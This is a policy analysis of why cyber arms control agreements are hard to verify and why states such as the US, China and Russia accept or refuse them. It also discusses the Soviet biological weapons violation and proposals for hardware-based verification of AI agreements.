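Copying also makes it harder to verify that a state has destroyed its tools. If Norland promises to destroy its tools, it can delete them in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a memory stick. In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the Air War College, the American government analyst Rogers (2010) asks how a state could ever prove that a file was gone. Rogers also expects governments to show inspectors tools that no longer work while developing better ones.

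A government can also cheat through other people. It could close its military hacking unit, then buy the same service from a contractor or tolerate a criminal gang that shares what it steals. Investigators who trace an intrusion to such a group still have to show that officials ordered it. The connection can be unclear, as with the Chinese contractor i-Soon, which allegedly hacked some victims before it had a buyer.

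During the Cold War, each superpower used satellites to check the other's missiles. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a satellite only watches, whereas the cyber equivalent is to break into the other state's networks and inspect them. The state being inspected cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, and a treaty that banned intrusions would also ban this way of enforcing it. In *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith could similarly think of no way to demonstrate limits except "allowing the adversary to live in one's networks".

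Detection often comes late, as it did with SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon. In the model, a cheat who gets caught gains nothing, but a state exposed after five years has already had five years of benefit. Borghard and Lonergan add that late punishment deters less, and that the victim also has to persuade other parties to the treaty, some of which cannot check the evidence. A cheat therefore has less to fear than the share of operations eventually discovered would suggest.

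### Why a state cannot show its exploits

A treaty might let each state keep a small number of exploits instead of banning them altogether. Suppose Norland may hold 20 exploits, and inspectors from Sudland come to count them. To confirm that a file is a working exploit, the inspectors have to read the code or watch it run, and either way they learn which product has the flaw. Sudland's engineers can then protect their own computers. If Sudland tells the software's maker, the exploit will soon stop working against everyone who installs the fix.

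Unlike a missile, a cyber tool can become useless once inspectors have seen it. Rogers calls this weakness perishability and thinks it would undermine a treaty. Norland would lose any exploit it honestly declared, so it would declare its oldest ones. Sudland could also copy the exploits it saw and use them in its own research. Rogers therefore expects the main benefit of such a treaty to be intelligence about other states' tools, and thinks inspections could even start an arms race.

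A total ban avoids this problem because Norland would have nothing to declare. The inspectors would then have to verify that no exploit existed anywhere in the country, including on the computers of companies that write exploits to test their own defences. Those companies would object to handing over their files for the same reason.

### When the inspector is the threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states refuse limits. A state that wants a deal can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would catch any cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. In the paper's formal model, such a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating would be, as long as the inspections reveal nothing else of military use.

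In practice, inspectors learn much more than whether a state is complying. A treaty needs enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the treaty. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Sometimes detecting cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, and then no deal is possible.

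In the Norland example, suppose Sudland opens its networks just enough to raise the chance of detection to 0.5. Norland's inspectors learn how the defence ministry's computers connect and which ones lack the latest fixes. If this makes a surprise attack worth 4 to Norland, while restraint is worth only 3, Sudland has to expect an attack. With less access, the inspectors would be harmless but would miss too much. The two states may therefore fail to agree on a treaty even if both prefer it to competition.

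Inspections can reveal information that would help an attacker, and this problem is especially severe for cyber inspections. A weapons inspector at a factory may notice something that would help a bomber pilot, but an inspector with a working account on a government network already has the access that an attacker spends months trying to get. A Lawfare article suggested that Cyber Command was unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors, and that the treaty was unlikely to get the 67 Senate votes it would need.

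Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence comes from older weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but because of the obstruction, the inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on battleships, which spies could check without inspectors, but not on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman say cyber weapons are harder to limit than equally powerful warships because they lack a warship's size and distinctly military appearance.

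They also argue that inspections are riskier for a secretive state than for an open one. Where the government controls the press and the armed forces help keep the regime in power, inspectors may uncover corruption or dissent as well as weapons. This would give China and Russia a reason to resist inspectors even if they intended to comply, so their resistance alone is poor evidence of a plan to cheat.

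Coe and Vaynman doubt that the other motive, the wish to stay ahead, would by itself prevent a deal. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest cost. A leader could ask for a treaty that preserved its lead, or for payment, as Norland could from Sudland. This reasoning fits weapons that a state holds mainly to improve its bargaining position. It fits hacking less well, because agencies use their access every day and want the information itself. The two sides would also struggle to agree on a payment, because governments cannot measure one another's strength in cyberspace, as Borghard and Lonergan note.

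A state may even seek a treaty to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that successful agreements have served several of them at once. One example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States could in principle support a cyber treaty that restricted its rivals' strengths more than its own.

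### Tools that soldiers and civilians share

The difficulty of inspecting a dual-use technology, one with both military and civilian uses, depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely armies and economies use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, looking closely reveals many unrelated secrets. Being dual-use does not by itself set cyber tools apart, because nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart.

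| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | In wide use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Cyber tools | No | Yes | No capability limit |

Nuclear inspectors have to look closely because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy, so inspecting it reveals little about a country's conventional forces or banks. An inspector looking for exploits would have to search the computers that run those forces and banks.

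Anti-satellite weapons are probably the closest comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but could not devise a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem in principle but would reveal too much about American military and commercial satellites.

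Bad relations between the superpowers were also an obstacle for much of that period, and the table's four rows are too few to separate their effect from that of technology. Biotechnology is also a partial exception. States banned biological weapons even though biotechnology is widely used and a vaccine laboratory is hard to tell from a weapons laboratory. The ban had no inspections, and the result became the main precedent for the fear of unequal compliance.

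### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

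The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and at about the same time began a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest in the world and says it lasted at least into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax killed 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed bad meat. American and Russian researchers could interview survivors and study health records only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They traced the outbreak to a secret military laboratory, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported.

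The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades while the United States complied. This strongly supports doubts that Russia would honour a cyber treaty, especially since exploits are easier to hide than the fermentation tanks used to make biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence that the United States would obey a treaty that harmed its interests. The United States had dropped its biological weapons programme three years before the convention, so it gave up little by complying. Complying alone also did less harm than the model's −4 would suggest, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the United States, which still had its nuclear forces.

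Soviet officials also thought that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes research by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas showing that American intelligence had deliberately spread false stories about a secret US programme. Soviet leaders believed the stories, which appear to have encouraged them to produce more anthrax. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so the deception did not start it. Without inspections, neither government could check its beliefs about the other.

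The convention remains in force despite the breach. A War on the Rocks article that covers more than the American and Russian agreements concludes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

### Would only the democracies comply?

The Cipher Brief, an American security website, argues that a pledge not to plant malware in infrastructure would restrain the "legalistic United States" but not Vladimir Putin, who could break it secretly and largely get away with it. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) argues that because states can deny what they do in cyberspace, a government may promote a treaty to restrain those who take it seriously, while keeping its own ability to break it at will.

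The argument depends on what would happen inside each country. If the United States signed a ban, government lawyers would tell the NSA to stop. If it carried on, a contractor might go to a newspaper, as Edward Snowden did, and Congress might hold hearings. A company that found an American implant in its products could publish the details or sue. Russian and Chinese officials have much less to fear from journalists, judges or companies. This is why the model gives Norland a 0.7 chance of exposure and Sudland only 0.2.

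An open society may also suffer more from complying alone. *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities*, by Goldsmith and a co-author, argues that free speech, privacy, the rule of law, lightly regulated markets and heavy use of digital technology leave the United States exposed to the theft of secrets, foreign propaganda and low-level disruption. This argument is about the damage an open society would suffer, so it could be right even if every government cheated at the same rate.

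The argument's assumption that cheating is easier to detect in democracies than in closed states is uncertain. Snowden's leak also showed that a democracy could run a huge hacking programme for years before a contractor exposed it. No treaty forbade the programme, so the case does not show that the United States would have broken one. Secrets also leak from closed states, as the i-Soon and Vulkan files showed. The public record leans heavily towards Russian and Chinese operations, so American cheating might be harder to detect than theirs if a treaty relied on victims to find intrusions.

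Voters may not hold a government to its promises either. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is a public promise, which would damage the government's reputation if broken. But they doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. The same doubt applies to a promise not to hack Russia.

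They also point out that a rival has to trust future governments. A president who sincerely intends to comply may be succeeded by one who does not. Elections make such changes more visible in a democracy, although autocrats change their minds too. A country that gains a large advantage may also develop new aims.

### The same suspicion in Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China have their own version of the theory, in which the United States writes rules for others and exempts itself. Both governments accuse the NSA of hacking them. Russia also believes that large technology firms work for their home countries' armed forces, so it might consider inspections of American government networks inadequate because they would leave out the companies.

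Some American proposals support this complaint. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake published a plan for limiting cyber war in 2010. Goldsmith, in *Cybersecurity Treaties*, notes that they left out attacks on military targets, at which the United States is good, and espionage, on which it depends. Clarke and Knake opposed a limit on spying partly because other countries might regularly violate it. Their rules would have applied equally to every country, but the exceptions matched American strengths. The plan reflected both the desire to keep a useful capability and the expectation that others would cheat.

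The Hoover Institution, which published Goldsmith's essay, summarises his objections as a clash of interests, the deep constraints that the United States would have to accept in return for benefits, and the difficulty of verification. Only the last is about cheating, so better detection would leave the treaty's constraints on the United States unchanged.

Russia and China's complaint is hard to reconcile with their support for a treaty. If they expected the United States to sign, cheat and escape detection, they would be in Norland's position and should refuse the treaty. They might think that American leaks would expose any cheating, which would mean accepting the claim that democracies are easier to hold to their word. They might value being able to call American operations illegal even if those operations continued. Or they may not expect the treaty to be concluded.

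### Rules that need no inspectors

Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that much of this theory applies to a kind of treaty few of them propose. They accept that nobody could count exploits, and would instead limit what states do with them. A treaty could forbid the first use of cyber weapons, or attacks on hospitals and power grids. Inspectors would not need to enter military networks, because a blackout is visible to everyone it affects, though someone would still have to work out who caused it.

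Investigators can often do that for a major attack, given time and money, but many governments lack both. Supporters would therefore create an international body to collect and analyse the evidence. Their model is the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. That treaty is not yet in force, but it provides for 337 facilities whose data all members can use. A finding from such a body would probably carry more weight than an accusation by the victim, especially after the United States accused Iraq of having weapons that were never found. The treaty could also authorise sanctions and offer technical help or money for repairs, to give countries with no offensive programme a reason to join.

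In the model, a narrow limit on use makes cheating easier to detect, because the damage is visible, and less valuable, because a government gains little by secretly shutting down a foreign hospital. If an undetected violation were worth 3.5 instead of 5 and nothing else changed, the required chance of detection would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, which even secretive Sudland just reaches. But a narrow treaty would also protect less, so mutual restraint would be worth less than 3 and the required chance of detection would rise again.

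A leading power should also prefer a limit on use to a limit on capability, because a use limit would let it keep its tools, its skilled staff and most of its spying. Neither motive, in its simple form, easily explains why the United States refuses to support any new obligation. Washington may value the freedom to cause blackouts more than the theory assumes, or it may suspect that a modest treaty would lead to a broader one.

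The supporters' plan is weakest where investigators need secret intelligence to identify an attacker. An international body would either have to do without that intelligence or persuade governments to share it in front of the accused state's representatives. Governments can share seismic readings, by contrast, without exposing a spy. Supporters also cite the chemical and biological weapons conventions as proof that treaties can handle dual-use technology, but only the chemical convention has inspectors and a permanent organisation, and the Soviet Union broke the biological one on a huge scale.

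A limit on use would also leave prepositioned access, such as Volt Typhoon's, in place. It might fail when it mattered most, because the penalties in a cyber treaty would hardly deter a government that had decided to fight a war over Taiwan. The limit could still reduce attacks in peacetime and give states a shared understanding of which operations are unacceptable.

Several opponents of a treaty support alternatives that need no new law. Rogers proposes agreement on which targets are acceptable, based on the existing law of armed conflict. Borghard and Lonergan recommend confidence-building measures, such as direct communication between rivals. These steps require less trust because a state that takes them gives up no capability, even if its rival ignores them.

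### Proving restraint with hardware

Researchers on AI are trying to avoid the transparency–security trade-off with machines that could confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways of checking how a state uses big collections of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips
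- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work by other states

The states involved would jointly vet the monitoring devices, which could then check intercepted data against the operator's declarations without giving foreign inspectors the model or its code. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. But engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip-based methods until research advances substantially.

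*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each advanced AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one of two processors for each chip, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. If one bloc planted a secret weakness, it could not exploit it without the other's help.

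These methods would cover only part of the cyber problem. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. A few specialists writing an exploit on laptops would not appear in the data, and neither would long-standing access to a power company's network.

Aarne and Petrie also offer a payoff model of an AI agreement. They assume that mutual compliance is worth 1, while losing an AI race and a catastrophe that ruins both sides are each worth 0. A state should then comply if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by its chance of winning if it cheats, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state should comply unless cheating gives it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold drops to 56 per cent.

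Much of the stability in this model comes from the danger that a race would destroy everyone, and ordinary hacking poses no obvious equivalent threat. A leading state that is confident of winning and not very worried about catastrophe still has no reason to join, however well the chips can be used to monitor its rivals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions until joining became worthwhile.

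## The cyber agreements these states have accepted, refused and broken

The five states have made cyber agreements, most of them modest. These are better evidence of motives than a model is, because each government had to decide what it would give up. A government that mainly fears cheating should sign agreements whose violations it can detect. One that wants to keep an advantage should accept rules on things it does badly or not at all. One that is protecting its supply of intelligence should keep limits on ordinary spying out of every agreement it signs.

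### What Obama and Xi promised

For years, Chinese hackers stole trade secrets from American companies. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai cite an independent commission's estimate that intellectual property theft cost the American economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 per cent of it. They add that the effect of hacking on American competitiveness is hard to measure.

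Washington put pressure on Beijing in stages. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. That summer, newspapers reported that the administration was ready to use the order against Chinese state companies. Sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi's visit to Washington in September, so Beijing sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

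The two presidents announced the result on 25 September 2015. According to the White House, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to:

- answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from their territory
- hold high-level talks on cybercrime twice a year
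- set up a hotline for disputes over those requests
- create a group of senior experts to discuss norms

The pledge was political, with no inspections and no agreed penalties. It restricted only a narrow use of cyber capabilities, and compliance depended on intent. A Chinese unit that stole jet engine plans for the air force could claim to be complying, but it would be in breach if it gave the same plans to a civilian manufacturer. The American victim might discover the theft in either case but would seldom see who received the plans.

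Obama told reporters at the summit that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If that was true, the pledge required no change in American behaviour. It also left out the spying both governments valued most. In June 2015 the United States had disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of about 22 million current and former government employees. Officials privately blamed China. Yet Litwak and King (2015) note in *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed grudging admiration and said American agencies would do the same to other governments.

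China had called the American distinction between commercial and other spying hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden's leaks. It now accepted the distinction and repeated the promise to Britain, Canada and Australia. In November 2015 the Group of Twenty, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and Britain, endorsed the same rule.

### The fall in Chinese intrusions

The best-known measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected American organisations. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* notes that about 60 intrusions were active in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in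 U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall in two years and said that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. The pledge may have kept intrusions low afterwards, but it cannot explain most of the fall.

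FireEye gave several causes without ranking them. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and an anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from hacking for private profit. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, and Washington had brought charges and threatened sanctions. Lawfare read the report as mainly crediting Xi's reforms. MIT Technology Review reported that some Obama administration officials saw the figures as a success for their policy.

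Hacking may also have fallen less than the figures indicate. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, points out that the hackers may have learned to evade FireEye, chosen fewer targets or met better defences. FireEye could see only some networks, mainly those of its customers. Segal adds that even a real fall in hacking would not prove compliance, because the pledge banned only theft meant to help companies compete.

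Other companies' observations conflict. Costin Raiu, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, told Dark Reading that Chinese-speaking groups "completely went silent" in the United States and Britain after the two pledges. But FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so even this case does not clearly show a broken pledge.

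### Accusations of breach

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. A year later, according to Reuters, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although he added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015.

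Britain made its own accusation in December 2018, when the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* attributed the work of a group called APT 10 to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way to reach many clients at once. Britain said the break-ins had been going on since at least 2016, within about a year of China's promise to Britain.

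Segal and Laskai suggest two explanations. One is that Beijing never meant to stop. In this account, it was already moving espionage from noisy military units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and it presented the resulting lull as a concession. The other is that China held back while relations were good and resumed when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The British evidence favours the first, because APT 10's campaign began before Trump took office. Both could still be partly right, since different Chinese agencies may have behaved differently.

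The United States signed the pledge even though many experts expected China to cheat and nobody could check the central term, so fear of cheating does not seem to rule out every agreement. But the pledge was unusual. In the Norland model, complying alone left Washington no worse off than having no deal, so it would lose nothing by being wrong about China. China gave up more, at least for a time, and in return it avoided sanctions and got a successful state visit. No other government has had to decide on these terms whether to give up something it relies on for security.

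### A treaty between Russia and China

Russia and China went further on paper, signing a treaty on information security on 8 May 2015. Article 4 gives each state an equal right to protect its information resources against "misuse and unsanctioned interference, including computer attacks", and bars each from carrying out such actions against the other.

Some commentators called this a non-aggression pact. Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*, doubted that description because the two governments could interpret "misuse" and "unsanctioned interference" very differently. The threats listed in the treaty include information that might harm a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". The treaty provides for contact points, joint research and two consultations a year, but Korzak describes no way of checking whether either side obeys Article 4.

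Evidence of hacking between China and Russia soon appeared. FireEye recorded Chinese groups sending malicious emails to possible Russian defence organisations in the second half of 2015. Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 listed APT28, a group run by Russian intelligence, among the hacking groups active in China in 2016. *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* (Laskai and Grigsby, 2017) cautions that Qihoo did not make clear whether APT28 was targeting Chinese organisations or only using their computers to reach victims elsewhere.

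More recent cases fit the same pattern. *Jewelbug*, a report from the security company Symantec, describes a Chinese group that spent the first five months of 2025 inside a Russian IT company's network. The group had access to the company's software build systems and could have used them to reach its customers, as the SVR did through SolarWinds. *The New York Times* reported, drawing partly on a leaked document from Russia's FSB, that Chinese hackers had repeatedly targeted Russian agencies and defence companies since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Brovko's *Chinese hackers steal Russian military secrets despite Putin and Xiʼs ʼboundless partnershipʼ* summarises the findings and dates the sharp increase in hacking to May 2022. The hackers wanted to learn how modern armies and Western weapons perform in battle.

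Laskai and Grigsby correctly expected Beijing to keep quiet about Russian hacking. If China accused Russia based on a security company's report, it would endorse the kind of evidence that Western companies use against China. Also, neither government wanted to damage the relationship, so each could keep spying and cite the treaty as proof of friendship.

Private companies made most of these attributions, and some of the Chinese hackers may have been freelancers. Russia and China might also argue that spying is not a "computer attack". If they are right, the treaty does not restrict their spying on each other, even though both governments call for binding rules. If spying does count, both have probably broken the treaty. Either possibility weakens Russia's claim at the United Nations that only legally binding rules can guarantee compliance.

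### Hotlines and a list of 16 sectors

American agreements with Russia have been more limited. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three channels to keep a cyber incident from becoming a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical warnings. Officials could send urgent questions through the centres the superpowers set up in 1987 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The White House's cyber coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

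These were only confidence-building measures. The United States suspended a related working group after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the nuclear centres kept running. Shortly before the American election of 2016, the Obama administration used the link between them to warn Moscow against interfering. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks went on publishing them until the vote. The link let the two governments communicate but gave Russia no new reason to stop.

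President Biden tried a more specific approach. In May 2021 a ransomware gang caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. When Biden met Putin in Geneva the next month, he gave him a list of the 16 sectors that American policy defines as critical infrastructure and said they should be off limits to attack. The sectors range from energy and water to banking and food, and together they cover a large part of the economy.

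Putin did not publicly accept the list, but he agreed to expert consultations. Biden did not publicly promise to spare the same sectors in Russia. He said he had reminded Putin of American cyber capabilities and asked how Putin would feel if ransomware struck the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. The list was therefore a demand backed by a threat, which makes it a poor test of whether either government would accept an equal limit.

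The talks did lead to some action on crime. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and said it had acted at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the consultations ended. In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn attacked a water system, one of the targets on Biden's list, and made a tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas. American prosecutors later alleged that Russia's military intelligence service had founded, funded and directed the group.

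Litwak and King wrote in October 2015 that Washington and Beijing were negotiating what would be the first cyber arms control agreement, a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The two governments never announced such a ban. Obama had supported the idea of an international framework while saying of the United States that "we're still the best at this", so he was willing to discuss a limit on use even though he believed his country was ahead. His administration had also decided against a cyberattack on Libya's air defences in 2011, partly because Russia and others might treat it as a precedent.

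Since then, governments have mostly returned to hotlines. In January 2026 British and Chinese security officials set up a "Cyber Dialogue", according to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). It lets senior officials discuss incidents privately and is meant to prevent escalation. Computer Weekly noted that the officials involved did not expect it to end Chinese attacks. The forum is much less ambitious than the promise China made to Britain in 2015.

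### Rules for criminals and for companies that sell hacking tools

The five governments have also taken positions on four wider agreements, of which two are cybercrime treaties and two are voluntary. The table gives their positions at the end of 2025.

| State | Budapest Convention (treaty, 2001) | UN cybercrime convention (treaty, opened October 2025) | Paris Call (voluntary, 2018) | Pall Mall code of practice (voluntary, 2025) |
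|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 2007 | Not signed | Joined in 2021 | Supports |
| China | Outside | Signed | Outside | Outside |
| Russia | Outside | Signed | Outside | Outside |
| United Kingdom | Party since 2011 | Signed | Supported from the start | Co-founder, with France |
| Israel | Party since 2016 | Not signed | Did not join at the launch | Outside |

The Budapest Convention, drawn up by the Council of Europe, requires states to make hacking a crime and help one another's police obtain electronic evidence. One article lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. Russia objected that this violated its sovereignty and refused to join, although it belonged to the Council of Europe at the time.

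Russia then promoted a treaty of its own at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024, and the treaty gained more than 70 signatories after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It will take effect only after 40 ratifications, and states can sign until 31 December 2026. Governments that join must criminalise hacking and share electronic evidence for any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that repressive governments will use this to pursue critics abroad. Britain signed despite these concerns, but the United States did not, saying it was still reviewing the text.

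Neither treaty restrains intelligence services much. Both require states to punish people who enter computers "without right", and the official commentary on the Budapest Convention explains that conduct under lawful government authority is unaffected. An NSA employee who hacks a Russian ministry on orders commits no crime under American law, and the same is true under Russian law of an SVR officer who hacks an American agency.

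The Paris Call, a French initiative, contains nine principles, including the protection of infrastructure and elections. One principle asks supporters to prevent companies from hacking back at attackers for their own purposes. The United States accepted this in 2021. Its more recent plan to let vetted companies attack foreign criminal groups fits awkwardly with that principle, though it may be compatible with the wording because the government would approve each operation.

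The Pall Mall Process deals with companies that sell spyware, exploits and hacking services. Britain and France launched it in London in 2024, and in 2025 a group of governments endorsed a code of practice. Under the code, these governments are supposed to control exports, avoid irresponsible sellers and supervise how their own agencies use what they buy. The code does not cover tools that an agency's own staff write, so it restricts a country with a large in-house programme less. Enforcement depends on each government. In 2025 the American immigration service revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, months after Washington announced its support for the code.

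The five states only partly follow a pattern of accepting rules on criminals and vendors while refusing rules on their own services. The treaties fit this pattern fairly well, since all five states have signed at least one cybercrime convention and none has signed a treaty that clearly limits its own spying. But Israel, which licenses one of the world's best-known spyware industries, stays outside the code on vendors, and the Obama–Xi pledge did restrict what state agencies could do.

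What a government would have to give up explains more of these choices than who does the hacking. The United States promised to give up commercial spying, which it said it did not do. Britain helped write rules for an industry that matters less to it than to Israel. Russia promoted a crime treaty even though many ransomware gangs operate from its territory. It can join without handing over its own citizens because its constitution forbids extraditing them. This explanation also has a weakness, because outsiders usually judge how much a government would give up under a rule by whether it accepts the rule, which makes the explanation impossible to disprove.

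Eight or so agreements are enough to disprove the claims that governments never make cyber promises without a means of verification and that they always keep legally binding ones. None of the agreements contained a verified capability limit, so they cannot show what would persuade a leading power to accept one. The states also made them at different points in their relations with one another, so nobody can separate the effect of the terms from that of the politics.

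### Do stronger cyber powers cooperate less?

Comparing more countries can help make up for the shortage of cases. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (Ruohonen, 2020) used the data behind the 2020 edition of Harvard's cyber power index to test whether, among 29 countries, states with more capability cooperate less, states that use their power cooperate less, and small states cooperate more.

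Ruohonen measured cooperation by the number and formality of a country's cyber agreements and by a score between 0 and 1 for its support of norms, based mostly on whether it took part in international bodies. The measure of military capability combined the country's published strategy, the size of its cyber forces and the age of its cyber command. The measure of power used counts of attributed state operations and official statements about destructive capability. The five countries classed as small were Estonia, Lithuania, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland.

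| Characteristic | Correlation with agreements | Correlation with support for norms |
|---|---|---|
| Military cyber capability | −0.32 | −0.48 |
| Demonstrated cyber power | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Small state | 0.04 | −0.06 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that cooperation fell in a perfect straight line as capability rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Only the −0.48 correlation was statistically significant, and it remained so in a regression that accounted for power and size. But Ruohonen thought the effect too small to matter and rejected all three ideas. Adding a marker for China, Russia and the United States made no notable difference.

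Ruohonen had weaker grounds for rejecting the first idea than the other two. The rejection relied partly on the regression coefficient being tiny, but its size depends on the units used. A correlation of −0.48 is moderate, and the regression accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in support for norms. But the sign changed when Ruohonen used Harvard's own, broader capability score, with more capable countries cooperating more. Perhaps rich, technically advanced countries join many international bodies, while those with large cyber forces join fewer. With only 29 countries, a few unusual ones could produce either result.

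Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether states accept limits, because police agreements and seats on standards committees both count as cooperation here, and neither stops a state from building exploits. The United States was one of two countries that stood out for their many agreements, and it also scored high on norms, but it can still refuse a binding limit.

### How states treated earlier new weapons

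Mazanec (2015), in *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, compares cyber weapons with chemical and biological weapons, the bombing of cities, and nuclear weapons, all of which were once new and threatened civilians. Mazanec was answering two scholars who had argued that the great powers would inevitably agree on rules for cyberspace.

Mazanec concludes that restraint took hold mainly when powerful states thought it served their interests. Competition among the eight great powers of 1910 made it harder to agree on limits to bombing. States also dropped new norms quickly under pressure, as they did with those against gas and bombing in the First World War.

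Several secondary conditions can also make a rule easier to establish. It helps if the weapon has not yet spread, if the rule resembles an existing one, or if one state dominates the technology and can shape the terms. Mazanec found most of these conditions missing for cyber weapons. More than 30 countries were already including them in military plans, and no state had a monopoly like the one the United States briefly held over the atomic bomb. A widespread belief that defence is inadequate increases interest in rules, but it also leads states to keep their own weapons for retaliation.

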